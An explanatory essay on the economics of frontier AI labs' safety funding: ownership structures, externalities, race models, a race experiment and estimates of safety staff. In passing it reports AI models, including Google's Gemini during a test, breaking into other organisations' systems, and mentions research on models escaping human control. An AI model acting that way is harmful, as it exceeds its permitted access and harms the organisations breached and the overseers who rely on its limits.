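# Why frontier AI labs do or do not fund safety research on their own initiative

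## What it means for a lab to fund safety research unprompted

A frontier AI lab is a company that trains general-purpose AI models at or near the highest level of capability. A single general-purpose model can write software, answer questions, analyse data and carry out long tasks on a computer, whereas older systems did a single job. Frontier labs also pay for much of the research meant to keep their models safe. If they would do so without laws, public scandals or outside campaigns, governments can leave most of the work to them. Otherwise, the amount of safety research depends on how much pressure other people apply.

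Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute* lists the best-resourced of these developers as OpenAI, Anthropic, xAI and the labs inside Google and Meta. Alphabet owns Google and its lab, Google DeepMind. xAI is now part of SpaceX, a rocket and AI company that went public in June 2026 (Moran 2026, *Anthropic makes historic $2T debut on Wall Street*).

OpenAI and Anthropic have more unusual ownership and control. OpenAI began in 2015 as a nonprofit. When it finished restructuring in October 2025, the nonprofit, now the OpenAI Foundation, held 26% of the company, Microsoft held roughly 27%, and staff, former staff and investors held the rest. The Foundation appoints every member of the company's board, according to OpenAI's *Our structure*. Anthropic's shares began trading on 19 November 2026. Its seven co-founders jointly hold a single share that carries 50.1% of the vote, and the Long-Term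 Benefit Trust, which has no financial stake, elects four of the seven directors. Amazon's and Google's stakes are each worth more than $100 billion at the offer price, based on figures in The Tech Portal's *Anthropic opens at $111.50, breaching $2Tn valuation, but has pared gains since* (2026). Both companies are public benefit corporations, whose directors must weigh a stated public benefit alongside shareholders' returns. In practice, then, fairly few people decide what a lab does on its "own initiative", and they aren't always the ones who own most of the shares.

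### What a lab has to divide

Those people have three resources to split between making models more capable and making them safer: researchers, compute and time before release.

Compute is the processor time that a lab uses to train, study and run models, and it is the scarcest of the three resources. Gan (2026), in *Safety Research and the Allocation of Frontier Compute*, treats it as a fixed supply divided among capability research, safety research and customers. Extra compute for safety then has to come from customers, who get less service now, or from capability research, which delays the next model.

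Researchers can move between the two kinds of work, and AI agents now do part of the job. In April 2026 Anthropic published a demonstration in which nine Claude agents worked on an open-ended safety research problem. In 800 cumulative hours, and with roughly $18,000 of compute, the agents closed 97% of the performance gap that the task measured, while two human researchers closed 23% in a week, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic says Claude writes 80% of its own code*. Problems with a clear score are easier to automate, but the result suggests that a lab can increase its safety research without hiring anybody if it diverts compute from other uses.

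Time before release means the weeks a lab spends on testing or repairs when it could instead ship a model or start training the next one. Rivals keep working during those weeks, so the delay puts the lab at a competitive disadvantage.

### Alignment research, safety research and safeguards

People who argue about "safety spending" often have different activities in mind. One is alignment research, which is work on making AI systems, including those more capable than people, pursue what their developers and users intend. A familiar example is reinforcement learning from human feedback, in which people compare pairs of a model's answers and developers then train the model to give answers more like the preferred ones.

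Safety research includes alignment, interpretability (working out what happens inside a model), tests for dangerous capabilities and research on preventing misuse. For the July 2026 release of Claude Opus 5, Anthropic audited its behaviour over 3,200 sessions, and Britain's AI Security Institute supplied practice networks for testing the model's hacking skills (MINT Research, 2026).

Safeguards work means building and running filters, monitoring and security for particular products. For example, Opus 5 has classifiers, automatic screens that look for certain hacking requests and can pass those they flag to an older model. Running these screens may prevent harm, but it isn't research because it doesn't have to produce new knowledge.

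Any count of safety spending depends on where the lines between these categories are drawn. Anthropic released its own count in September 2026, in *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs*. According to The Indian Express' *Claude now leads a quarter of Anthropic’s work on next-generation AI*, safety made up about 6% of the company's research compute in a sample week, or 12% for the research that AI carried out itself, and Anthropic counted compute that advanced safety and capability equally as capability work. Training on human feedback is hard to classify under that rule, since it makes a model both better behaved and easier to sell. Ghaffary's *Anthropic says Claude drives over 25% of its research and development* described the same percentages as going to "safety monitoring", which would make them safeguards work. OpenAI said in August that new monitoring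 adds about 20% to its compute costs, according to Constantin's (2026) *OpenAI’s safety monitoring adds about 20% compute overhead*, but that figure includes no research.

The same lab's safety share can vary widely depending on which work counts as safety. Suppose a lab has 100 units of research compute and spends 6 on work that serves only safety and 10 on work that serves safety and capability equally. Monitoring uses another 20 units beyond the 100. The lab's safety share is 6% under Anthropic's rule, 16% if the shared work counts as safety, and 30% if monitoring counts too (36 units out of 120). Measuring compute also misses research that depends mostly on people's time, a limitation that Anthropic acknowledged, according to Business Today's *Anthropic says Claude now leads 26% of its AI R&D work*.

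### How labs pay for it

A lab can employ safety researchers, give those researchers compute, or make grants to people outside.

An in-house team has access that nobody else gets. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026), an evidence review that grew out of the 2023 government summit at Bletchley Park, notes that leading companies have internal systems more capable than the ones they release. It adds that independent researchers often lack the compute to study training methods properly. Some questions can therefore be studied only by the lab's own staff. But management chooses which questions the team studies, and can move the team to other work.

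Granting compute is a separate decision from hiring. A safety team can have good people but no processors to run experiments on, so headcount may overstate a lab's support for safety research. Felstead (2025), in *Enabling Frontier Lab Collaboration to Mitigate AI Safety Risks*, suggests that labs pool compute for safety work, partly so that it keeps its priority when resources run short.

Grants can come from a joint industry body or from an organization tied to one company. The Frontier Model Forum, an industry nonprofit, has an AI Safety Fund that supports independent research. Felstead lists the Forum's members as Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI, but not xAI. The OpenAI Foundation has earmarked $25 billion for medical breakthroughs and what it calls AI resilience, according to Maginative's *OpenAI Completes Restructuring*. EconoTimes' *OpenAI Foundation Held About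 $167 Billion in OpenAI Equity and Share Rights* (2026) puts the foundation's 2025 grants for all purposes at about $41 million, and its OpenAI equity and share rights at about $167 billion at the end of that year. The comparison is a little unfair because the restructuring closed only in late October, but it shows how large the gap can be between what a funder earmarks and what it pays out. Of the ways to fund safety research, grants also put a lab at the least disadvantage against its rivals, because they use its money but don't take up its compute or delay its releases.

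### Externalities and public goods

Externalities are a standard economic reason to expect labs to fund too little safety research if nobody pushes them. An externality is a cost or benefit that falls on people other than the one who decides. For example, a factory saves money by dumping waste in a river, and the town downstream pays for the clean-up.

Bengio and colleagues apply the idea to AI in their discussion of market failures. A company has less reason to pay to prevent harm that is spread over many people, arrives late or is difficult to trace. Their example is a system that lets people create sexual images of others without consent. The victims suffer psychological and social harm that never appears in the developer's accounts. Companies may therefore underinvest in reducing harm, including in research. Competition makes this worse, because a lab that holds back a model for more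 testing may lose customers to a less careful one. Courts could in principle make the developer pay for the harm, but it is often hard to tie a harm to a particular design choice, and responsibility is spread across the model's developer, the firms that build products on it and the people who use them.

The gap between what safety research is worth to society and what it is worth to a lab is widest for the largest harms. Anthropic told investors that damages from a catastrophic AI incident could be so great that the company couldn't insure against them, according to International Business Times Australia's *Anthropic IPO Filing Warns of Uninsurable Catastrophic AI Incident*. As an invented example, suppose an accident would do $10 trillion of damage and the lab responsible is worth $1 trillion. A research project that lowers the chance of the accident by one in a thousand is worth $10 billion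 to society. It is worth at most $1 billion to the lab's owners, since they can't lose more than the whole company. If the project costs $3 billion, a lab that cares only about returns will turn it down.

The other half of the argument is that published safety research also benefits a lab's rivals. A published alignment method is close to a public good, which is something that one person can use without leaving less for others and that is hard to keep anyone from using. The lab that found the method paid the whole cost, and every rival can use it. *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?* (2025) argues that these spillovers, together with large upfront costs, probably result in too little exploratory safety research, though it grants that firms have put a lot of effort into refining some methods that their own systems depend on. A formal model in *Market Incentives for AI Safety Investment*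 (Tsoy, 2026) supports a similar conclusion for companies that supply models to other businesses.

A lab can be expected to fund safeguards on its own products readily, and alignment work that makes a model more pleasant to use fairly readily. It will probably be reluctant to fund research that mainly benefits competitors and the public. Bengio and colleagues report that several companies released new models in 2025 with extra safeguards, after testing couldn't rule out that the models would help novices develop biological weapons. This is consistent with the prediction, because labs have the strongest incentive to fund safeguards.

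The prediction also assumes that owners want little besides profit. Leaders who want every lab to be safer will count it as a gain when a rival copies their method. Founders with 50.1% of the vote can act on that preference, at least while the company can pay its bills. The market-failure argument describes incentives and doesn't measure spending, so we can't use it to work out how far any particular lab departs from the prediction.

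### Where pressure comes from

External pressure comes from outside a lab's management and owners. Law is the clearest source. The European Union's AI Act, as Felstead notes, requires providers of general-purpose models with systemic risk to evaluate them, reduce the risks and report on them. Lawsuits can also apply pressure before any legislature acts. According to Moran, a coalition of advocacy groups is suing Anthropic and other developers, alleging that they knowingly built models capable of catastrophic harm. Journalists are another source. Google disclosed in September 2026, after an inquiry from the Wall Street Journal, that its Gemini model had broken into three companies during a test that May, according to KTVU's *Anthropic CEO announces delay in training company's latest AI model*. The remaining pressure comes from campaigners, customers and the hiring market.

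Governments also pressure labs without passing laws, and not always towards caution. Transformer's *The end of voluntary pauses* reported in February 2026 that the Pentagon had demanded that Anthropic allow the use of Claude for all lawful purposes, and that Anthropic had refused. When Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, called in September for regulation and a slower pace, President Trump dismissed fears about the technology as "a hoax". A lab that keeps funding safety despite such pressure gives better evidence of its own motives than one that adjusts its funding to suit the government.

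Pressure from staff is harder to classify. In July 2026, 1,134 employees of OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Meta signed an open letter, *Pacing the Frontier*, asking the United States for a way to pace automated AI development. OpenAI and Anthropic endorsed it, according to MINT Research's *Regulation and Frontier Governance* (2026). The signatories work inside the labs but mostly don't run them, and many employees at OpenAI and Anthropic also own shares. Two months later, OpenAI was rethinking its safety strategies in response to fears from "employees and others", according to The Information's *OpenAI and Anthropic Neared Deal to Stress-Test Each Other's AI*. It seems best to treat staff demands as a separate category and to name them wherever they played a part.

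Funding is also hard to classify as unprompted when it helps a lab hire or sell. A lab may fund alignment research because good researchers won't join otherwise, or because banks won't buy an unreliable model. Nobody has forced it to, but the spending would shrink if researchers and banks stopped caring.

### Telling initiative from response

A lab's unprompted safety funding is the amount it would spend on safety without outside pressure. Nobody can observe that amount, because every large lab now faces several kinds of pressure at once, including press scrutiny, and there is no otherwise identical lab without them to compare it with.

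Timing is limited evidence of whether a lab acted unprompted, because a lab can respond to a law that doesn't exist yet. Anthropic published its Responsible Scaling Policy, a set of rules linking its models' capabilities to required safety measures, when no statute called for one. Its co-founder Jared Kaplan later told Transformer that the company had hoped the policy might lead to a treaty or legislation. Anthropic may have been trying to bring rules about or preparing for rules it thought were coming, and it would be hard to tell which from outside. In September 2026, OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind were discussing cooperation on safety while senators negotiated a bill that would require safeguards from developers, according to Asianet Newsable's *OpenAI, Anthropic And Google DeepMind Discuss AI Safety*. The bill may have helped prompt the talks, but the reporting doesn't establish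 whether it did.

Comparing labs partly solves this problem. The five companies face much the same American laws and press coverage, so a large difference in what they fund probably reflects differences in their leaders, staff or customers. For any single decision, the three most useful questions are what the lab did, what it cost, and what pressure came before it.

On 30 November 2026, for example, Anthropic announced that it was putting off the initial training of its next model from November to January, a delay of at least six weeks. It had also reassigned dozens of employees to security, safeguards and alignment and was moving over 100 more, according to Daily Sabah's *Anthropic delays next AI model by at least 6 weeks*. Only part of that work is research by the definitions above. The delay mattered because the leading American companies are, by Amodei's estimate, rarely more than a few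 months apart. Investors didn't seem to mind. Anthropic's shares rose 15.9% that day, although a single day's move can have many causes.

WPXI's *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns* reports that Amodei said no particular incident prompted the delay. But since July, OpenAI, Anthropic, Meta and Google had each disclosed that their models had broken into other organisations' systems, over a thousand employees across the industry had signed the open letter, and Congress had begun work on several bills. The delay was voluntary in the sense that no law required it, but it is poor evidence of what Anthropic would have done without this pressure.

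## What economic models and experimental games predict

Economists have tried to work out from a lab's incentives what it would spend on safety unprompted.

### A worked example

Suppose, using invented numbers, that spending an extra $1 billion on safety research would cut the chance of a disaster by 0.05 percentage points. The disaster would cost the lab $1 trillion and everyone else $50 trillion. The research is then worth $0.5 billion to the lab (0.05% of $1 trillion) and $25.5 billion to the lab and everyone else combined. A lab that counts only its own losses would not fund the research, because it costs twice what the lab would gain.

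Now suppose the same research makes the lab's product more reliable and brings in $0.7 billion of revenue. The lab gets back $1.2 billion on the $1 billion it spends, so it funds the research. But the research also takes people and compute away from the next model. If the lab expects to lose another $1 billion by falling behind a rival, the project costs $2 billion in all and the lab declines again.

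Even a little concern for other people would also change the prediction based on pure profit-seeking, because the harm to others is so large. In the simplest version, without the revenue or the rival, the lab breaks even if its leaders count each dollar that other people lose as a loss of two cents to themselves. With the revenue and the rival included, the figure is 3.2 cents.

Most of the formal work is about the revenue and the rival.

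### Safety that customers pay for

Tsoy models the revenue of a company that provides a language model to several competing businesses, such as travel agencies that use it as a chatbot. The chatbot sometimes makes mistakes, like giving customers unqualified legal advice about cancelling a booking, and the agencies bear the cost. The provider decides how much safety training to do, then bargains with each agency over a fee. Each agency can add its own safety training before deciding how much to sell. More training data reduces mistakes, with diminishing returns.

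The agencies generally spend more on safety than would maximise their joint profit. An agency whose chatbot makes fewer mistakes has lower costs and takes business from its rivals, so they have a reason to spend more too. Some of this spending only moves customers between agencies, though the customers get safer chatbots. The provider may spend too little, because its training improves every agency's chatbot but it receives only part of that benefit in fees. A legal minimum raises safety spending in the model, although a strict one cuts profits and might drive the provider out of the market.

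A frontier lab that sells access to its models is in the provider's position. The basic model assumes the provider isn't liable for accidents, but Tsoy finds that making it liable leads to a similar case. More importantly, Tsoy leaves out catastrophic risks and covers only errors that extra training data reduces in a predictable way.

*When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?* argues that competition gives labs good reason to fix frequent failures such as made-up answers, because unreliable models are slow to win customers in areas like finance. Work on rare and uncertain catastrophes brings no clear competitive advantage. The $0.7 billion figure in the worked example is therefore plausible for research that makes a model more reliable, but probably much too high for research on whether a future model would try to escape human control.

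### The cost of falling behind

*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) presents an early model of how rivals affect safety. Several teams race to build the first powerful AI. Each team has a capability drawn at random between 0 and μ, and chooses a safety level s between 0 (no precautions) and 1 (total safety). Its score is its capability minus s, and the highest score wins. The winner's AI then works with probability s and otherwise causes a disaster.

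A team's payoff is 1 if its own AI works, 0 if there is a disaster, and 1 − e if a rival's AI works, where e stands for enmity. At e = 0 a team doesn't care whose AI works, and at e = 1 it considers a rival's success as bad as a disaster.

When no team knows anyone's capability, including its own, a team that lowers its safety by a small amount ε raises its chance of winning by ε/μ, and winning in place of a rival is worth s × e. The cut also adds ε to the chance of disaster if the team wins, and each of the n teams wins with probability 1/n. Teams stop cutting safety when the gain equals the loss, at s = μ/(en). If μ/(en) is more than 1, they stay at full safety.

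With μ = 1 and e = 1, two teams choose a precaution level of s = 0.5 and five teams choose s = 0.2, so going from two teams to five raises the chance of disaster from 50% to 80%. If two teams mind a rival's success half as much (e = 0.5), they take full precautions and the risk falls to zero.

In this model, competition does harm only if the teams care who wins. They may care because they want the money or because they think a rival would use the technology badly. An idealistic lab can therefore cut precautions as readily as one that wants profit, if it fears its competitors enough.

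The race is more dangerous when teams know their own capabilities, or everybody's. For two teams with μ = 1 and e = 1, either kind of knowledge raises the chance of disaster from 50% to 67%. A team that knows it is weak has more reason to take risks, and so does a leader that knows a rival is close.

In the model, teams compete in a single race with one winner, and a team that skimps on precautions always moves faster. Safety means the care that a team takes over its own project, so the model does not include shared research that could help all the teams. It is therefore more useful for explaining why a lab might rush its tests than why it might not fund safety research.

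*The AGI Race and Existential Risk* (Bueno de Mesquita, Dziuda and Polborn, 2026) models something closer to a budget decision. Firms divide scarce resources between speed and safety in a race to artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that performs a wide range of mental tasks at or above human level. If more firms share a fixed pool of resources, they put more of it into speed, and AGI is more likely to end in catastrophe when it arrives. Beyond a critical market size, firms race even though they expect achieving AGI to leave them worse off. Presumably a firm that dropped out would still be exposed to whatever its rivals built.

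In the model, consolidation can improve welfare in some environments, as can commitment devices that bind firms in advance. The model also implies that a small safety budget needn't mean a lab's managers are indifferent to safety, since they might choose a larger one if they had fewer competitors.

### When rivals can slow down together

*Cooperating Against Catastrophe* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026) models two firms that can watch each other and change course, as real labs can. At every moment, each firm chooses a development speed between 0 (a pause) and 1 (racing). A safety threshold, which might represent the state of alignment research, rises at a fixed speed g between 0 and 1. D is how far the more capable firm is above the threshold.

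The hazard, or rate of disaster per unit of time, is

- λ(D) = 0 when D is zero or negative
- λ(D) = λ₀ + φ(D) when D is positive.

Here λ₀ is a possible jump in risk at the threshold. The function φ starts at zero, and as D grows it never falls and never gets steeper. A disaster permanently ends both firms' profits. Until then, a firm's profits grow with its own capability at rate α and shrink with its rival's capability at a smaller rate β.

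Under the racing strategy, both firms go at full speed forever. Under the pacing strategy, firms that are level race up to the threshold and then move along it together at speed g. If they are level but slightly above the threshold, they pause until safety catches up. If they are too far above it, they race instead. A firm that is behind races to catch up. The leader chooses its best reply, which can mean pausing at once, racing for a while before pausing, or never pausing.

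Whether pacing can last depends on the "effective hazard", the constant hazard that would give racing from the threshold the same value as under the actual risk function. Joint pacing is worth at least as much to each firm as joint racing when the effective hazard is at least (1 − g)(α − β).

The condition is easiest to see with constant hazard, where the effective hazard is λ₀. Let g = 0.5 and α − β = 0.04, with time in years. Profits grow by 4% a year if both firms race and by 2% if both pace, so racing adds two percentage points of growth but carries the hazard λ₀. With a discount rate r and current profits set to 1, pacing is worth 1/(r − 0.02) and racing is worth 1/(r − 0.04 + λ₀). Pacing is worth at least as much as racing once λ₀ reaches 0.02, or roughly a 2% chance of disaster a year.

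A higher cutoff, (1 − g)α, determines whether racing can also last. If α is 0.10, it equals 0.05. There are then three regions of risk:

- Below 0.02, racing is an equilibrium, meaning that neither firm gains by changing its strategy alone. Permanent pacing from a tie on the threshold isn't.
- From 0.02 to 0.05, racing and pacing are both equilibria.
- Above 0.05, pacing is an equilibrium but constant racing isn't. A firm in the lead would gain by slowing down for a while, even against a rival that never slows.

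The middle region is the most relevant to labs that say they would slow down if others did. Except at its lower edge, both firms would be better off if both were pacing, but neither can bring that about by slowing down alone. A credible agreement could move them from racing to pacing without changing anyone's profits or values. They could sustain it by threatening to race forever after any breach.

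Secrecy weakens that threat. When Fudenberg and Koh let firms hide new capabilities before release, a longer delay gives a firm that cheats more time to build a lead, so pacing in the middle region survives only if the delay is short enough. In Armstrong and colleagues' model, by contrast, information increases the danger, because the race happens once and a team can use information only to decide when to gamble. In a continuing race, a firm that sees its rival speed up can respond, which makes speeding up less attractive. Real labs are probably closer to the continuing race, but each sees the others' internal systems only with a delay.

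In this model, neither firm pays for safety progress or can speed it up, so the model explains the pace of development but not the funding of safety research. It does suggest one reason to fund that research. Raising g from 0.5 to 0.75 would lower the threshold for joint pacing from 0.02 to 0.01, so the firms could agree to pace at a lower level of risk. But a firm that paid for the faster progress would share the benefit with its rival, so the public-good problem remains.

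### How much of the pressure is the prize

Gan (2026), in *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI*, tries to quantify the incentives to race. The model covers a "takeoff period", which runs from AI that automates machine learning engineering to AI that surpasses human scientists in every field. Each lab chooses what fixed share of its compute to devote to capability research. A catastrophe at any lab wipes out every lab's potential gains, and a lab that arrives earlier has better odds of winning a commercial prize.

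Gan asks how much risk a month's delay must remove before a lab accepts it. If one rule bound all the labs and maximised their joint payoff, the answer would be 0.25 points of cumulative hazard. A lab racing two others demands about 8.3 points, made up of

- 0.25 for discounting, since later profits are worth less
- 0.50 for the externality, since each lab counts only a third of the hazard that its own research adds
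- 7.5 for the contest, since delay lowers its odds of winning the prize.

The general formula is Nr + κ(N − 1)π, where N is the number of labs (here 3), r is the monthly discount rate (0.25%), π is the prize's share of the industry's value (half), and κ measures how much a head start matters (0.075). With κ at 0.075, a one-year lead multiplies a lab's odds against a rival by 2.5.

In the calibrated model, racing labs get through the takeoff period in 18 months, against 69 months under the common rule. The chance of catastrophe depends on which incentives remain:

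| Incentives to go faster, besides discounting | Compute spent on capability research | Chance of catastrophe |
|---|---|---|
| Contest and externality | 50% | 75% |
| Contest only | 3.1% | 33% |
| Externality only | 0.33% | 12% |
| Neither (common rule) | 0.06% | 6% |

The contest explains about 65% of the 69-percentage-point gap between racing and the common rule, averaged over the two orders in which the contest and the externality can be removed. Removing the contest first eliminates 63 of the 69 points, or 91% of the gap, but the contest accounts for only 39% if the externality is removed first. The order matters because each force amplifies the other. A lab that ignores two-thirds of the hazard it adds will take more risk for the same prize. The contest's average share falls to 44% if the chance of catastrophe at full speed is 25% instead of 75%.

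The figure of 7.5 should be read with particular caution. Gan took the 18 months and the 75% from a scenario by the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, then set the strength of the contest so that labs would choose to put half their compute into capability research. The contest term therefore includes everything that discounting and the externality don't explain. If labs actually race because their leaders underestimate the risk, this method would still attribute the racing to the prize.

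Gan also fixes safety research at 5% of compute. The labs' payoffs in the model don't include any value from serving customers, so a lab that could choose its safety share would move all its customer compute into safety, which no real company would do. Like Fudenberg and Koh, Gan therefore doesn't predict how much safety research a lab will fund.

In the model, if every lab has to raise its safety share to 25%, racing labs increase their capability research from 50% to 75% of compute, taking the whole increase from compute that would have served customers. The chance of catastrophe falls to 53.6%, compared with 4.1% if the labs also follow a common rule on speed. Because labs use part of the added safety to go faster, Gan expects that safety audits alone, such as those in the White House Accord of September 2026, will not slow the race. For the same reason, a growing safety budget is weak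 evidence of a lab's caution unless we also know whether the lab sped up.

A single lab that slows down achieves much less than a common rule, because its rivals slow only part of the way. Labs would also slow to the common-rule pace if they all published their capability findings immediately, since no lab could then get ahead and each would bear all the hazard its research added. Real labs release findings late or keep them private, and foreign rivals would also read published findings, so this is a benchmark rather than a practical proposal.

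### How people behave in a race game

These models assume that players calculate well. *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (Fernández Domingos and Han, 2026) tested a simpler race on 338 people recruited online. Each participant played one of two competing companies. In every round, each company chose Safe development, which moved it forward one step, or Unsafe development, which moved it forward 1.5 steps and gave a higher immediate payoff. The game lasted at least five rounds and then had a 20% chance of ending after each further round, so players couldn't plan for a known last round.

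The player who was further ahead at the end won 100 units of experimental money, and tied players split the prize. A winner or tied player could then suffer a setback and lose everything earned in the game. The chance of a setback was proportional to how often that player had chosen Unsafe, up to a maximum of 10%, 60% or 90% depending on the group. By a rough calculation from these payoffs, two players in the 90% group who always chose Unsafe could expect about 7 units each over nine rounds, compared with 59 each if both always chose Safe.

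Participants in all three groups often chose Unsafe. The researchers had predicted, in a preregistered plan, that people would play more safely when the maximum risk was 90% than when it was 60%, and that their general appetite for risk would predict their choices. The data supported neither prediction.

The clearest other pattern was that players copied their opponents. Among players who were level with their opponent and had just chosen Safe, the odds of choosing Unsafe were nearly twice as high if the opponent had just chosen Unsafe. Players who started with Unsafe also tended to choose it more often later.

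The evidence for the title's claim about falling behind is weaker. In the full analysis, after a round in which both players had chosen Safe, players were less likely to choose Unsafe when they were ahead. That result was barely significant (p = 0.048), and it was no longer significant when the researchers left out each player's first move (p = 0.113). Among players who had just chosen Unsafe against a Safe opponent, the estimate is slightly in the opposite direction. These analyses were exploratory, so confirming the results would require a new experiment.

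The experiment offers some evidence that people match a rival's risk-taking even when they could lose everything they have earned. If lab executives behave similarly, one lab's shortcuts could spread to others, and perhaps its restraint could too. But every participant had a rival, so the experiment can't show how people would have played without one. The risk also fell only on the person who took it, so the experiment leaves out the harm that a lab's risk-taking could do to others.

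### Limited liability and short horizons

Lawyers call a company "judgment-proof" when it lacks the assets to compensate its victims. If the $1 trillion in the worked example is everything the lab is worth, making it liable for the other $50 trillion of damage wouldn't change its decision.

*When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?* nevertheless concludes that this isn't the main distortion among the big developers. It considers a bill of $20 billion, roughly the most that commercial insurers could cover for one company. In 2025, Alphabet, Microsoft, Meta and Amazon could almost certainly have paid that, while OpenAI and Anthropic might have had to ask their investors for more money. This has changed for Anthropic, since $20 billion is now about 1% of the value at which it listed. But the conclusion depends on the size of the bill, and none of these companies could pay in full for the largest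 disasters that labs warn about.

The paper also discusses managers' short horizons, though it puts more weight on competition, research spillovers and overconfident founders. Managers usually hold a post for only a few years and answer to investors every quarter, which makes it hard to reward them for preventing something rare. In the worked example, if the lab's $0.5 billion gain from the research arrives evenly over ten years and an executive expects to stay for three, only $0.15 billion of it arrives during the executive's time there. A young company that is losing money may also see falling behind as a more immediate threat to its survival than a lawsuit over an accident that may never happen. Founders who control the votes, as Anthropic's do, can take a longer view.

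Insurance could bring some of these distant costs into the present, because a lab would pay a premium every year and could lower it by taking more care. The paper proposes compulsory cover for catastrophes, ideally from a mutual insurer that the labs would own together. Such an insurer could also fund shared safety research, since all its members would benefit. It probably wouldn't pay for entirely new ways of building AI, because they wouldn't make the products it already insured safer. Because the cover would be compulsory, the proposal is a way to make labs fund research rather than a prediction that they will do so unprompted.

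The American nuclear industry is the paper's example of companies that organised their own safety work. After the accident at Three Mile Island in 1979, plant owners realised that one operator's mistake could ruin all of them. They set up an institute that inspects plants, conducts research and reports on each operator's performance, and the industry's mutual insurer now requires membership. AI labs similarly share a reputation, so even a purely selfish lab has some reason to care about its rivals' safety. But the nuclear companies acted only after a serious accident, and the threat of stricter regulation seems to have helped keep their system working.

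### What society should be willing to pay

The models so far compare labs with one another or with what would be best for the industry. Jones (2025), in *How Much Should We Spend to Reduce A.I.'s Existential Risk?*, asks what would be best for people alive today. American agencies value a life at about $10 million when they set safety rules. At that value, avoiding a 1% chance of death is worth $100,000 to each person, more than annual economic output per head, which is about $85,000.

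In Jones's model, a typical person divides income between consumption now and reducing a one-time risk of extinction. If s is the share of income that goes to reducing the risk, the best choice satisfies

s/(1 − s) = η × δ × V.

Here η is the percentage fall in risk from spending 1% more, δ is the risk, and V is the value of the person's remaining life, measured in years of current consumption. Jones suggests 0.01 for η, 1% for δ and 180 for V, which gives 1.8%. The 1% risk is lower than the median estimate in a large survey of AI researchers, which was 5% or 10% depending on the question.

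The full calculation gives a higher figure, with a best share of 15.8% of GDP every year in the baseline case. That case assumes that spending can remove at most half of a 1% risk, that spending a whole year's GDP would remove half of that removable part, and that the danger comes in ten years. The best share falls to 8.3% if the initial risk is 0.5%. Across simulations with a wide range of assumptions, it averages above 8%, and most cases justify spending at least 1%. These calculations place no value on future generations. Spending nothing is best in some cases, mainly where the risk is low and money does little to reduce it.

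One percent of US GDP is roughly $300 billion a year. At that rate, the OpenAI Foundation's $25 billion commitment, which also covers medicine, would last about a month.

The weak point is η, because nobody has measured how much catastrophic risk a dollar of safety research removes. The answer may depend on whether there are enough good researchers and ideas to absorb the money. Jones told Gilson (2026), who wrote about the work for Stanford's business school, that he couldn't give the exact right number. The spending he models also isn't limited to research or to labs, so the result doesn't establish how much any company should spend. But it suggests that a lab could fund safety generously by industry standards and still spend far less than the public would want.

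### Which assumptions fit real labs

None of these models quite describes a lab's decision whether to pay for research that would help everyone avoid a catastrophe. In Tsoy's model, companies choose how much to spend on making AI models safer, but only against ordinary errors. In Armstrong and colleagues' model, teams choose precautions for their own projects. The models by Fudenberg and Koh and Gan cover shared catastrophes, but they fix safety progress or safety effort in advance. The case that labs underfund this research still rests mostly on the simple externality and public-good arguments, and the racing models explain why competition might make the underfunding worse.

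The assumption that speed and safety compete fits some kinds of safety research better than others. A lab gives up little by funding training on human feedback, because that training also helps sales. The assumption is much more realistic for work that uses scarce compute and helps only with future systems.

The value of a lead is harder to judge. Amodei estimates that the leading labs are only a few months apart, and in Gan's calibration a three-month lead over two tied rivals raises a lab's chance of winning the prize only from 33% to about 39%. Investors' calm response to Anthropic's delay is also weak evidence that a delay need not be ruinous. But a lab that expects AI to speed up its own research may believe that a small lead will grow, and it will act on that belief even if it is wrong.

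The assumption that labs seek only profit is probably least accurate for founder-controlled labs. In the worked example, only two or three cents of concern per dollar was enough to reverse the decision.

The models also assume that everyone agrees about the danger. In the Fudenberg and Koh example, a firm that puts the risk at 1% a year would rather race, while a firm that puts it at 6% would rather slow down, even if it has to do so alone for a while. Two labs with identical finances could therefore behave very differently, and an agreement between them could fail because one side thinks the risk is low.

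## How many staff, how much compute and how much money go to safety

Labs disclose little about what they spend on safety. The best public figures are an outside estimate of staff numbers, one week of Anthropic's compute records, and the accounts in Anthropic's share prospectus.

### Staff

The main cross-lab count of safety staff dates from March 2026 and appears in *Anthropic, OpenAI Talk Safety. Headcounts Don’t* (Olson, 2026), a Bloomberg column that Mint reprinted. The labs declined to tell Olson how many people they employed on safety, so Olson asked Glass.ai, a business intelligence firm in London, to work it out. Glass.ai searched LinkedIn profiles, company websites, news articles and other public sources for people doing safety work at OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Anthropic and xAI. It identified 373 people working on safety full time, about 3.4% of the four labs' combined staff of more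 than 11,000. Anthropic employed 119 of the 373. The count left out Meta.

Glass.ai's count may be too low because it misses people who have no public profile or don't describe their work online. It may also be too high because it includes people with generic titles such as "member of technical staff", participants in schemes that pay for bug reports, and fellows on temporary contracts. Glass.ai's definition of safety covered security and protecting users' mental health as well as alignment, so many of the 373 may do safeguards work, and the number doing safety research could be much smaller.

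OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic all told Olson that the estimates were too low, though none offered a better figure. Anthropic said that safety was part of all its key teams and that 119 "materially understates" how many people there work on reducing risks from advanced AI. xAI didn't reply.

If the true number of safety staff is two or three times Glass.ai's estimate of 373, they make up 6.8% or 10.2% of the 11,000 employees. The share would reach a quarter only if Glass.ai had missed more than six out of every seven safety employees. The 11,000 also include people in sales, law and administration, so the share among technical staff must be higher. If 5,000 of them did technical work (an invented figure), 373 would be about 7.5%.

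Anthropic is right that a count of full-time safety staff misses some safety work, such as that of an engineer who trains models four days a week and tests them for dangerous behaviour on the fifth. But a lab could easily survey its employees and publish the result. Until one does, outsiders can't tell whether this "embedded" work adds 50 people or 500.

A narrower definition gives much lower numbers. *AI Safety Field Growth Analysis 2025* estimates that the equivalent of 604 full-time staff worked on technical AI safety in 2025 across labs, universities and nonprofits, including 30 at Google DeepMind and 15 at OpenAI. Glass.ai's figure for those two labs plus xAI was 254. Growth between the two counts and the inclusion of xAI explain some of the gap, but most of it probably comes from the different definitions. The lower figures are also rough, and are likely to miss people who spend only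 part of their time on safety research.

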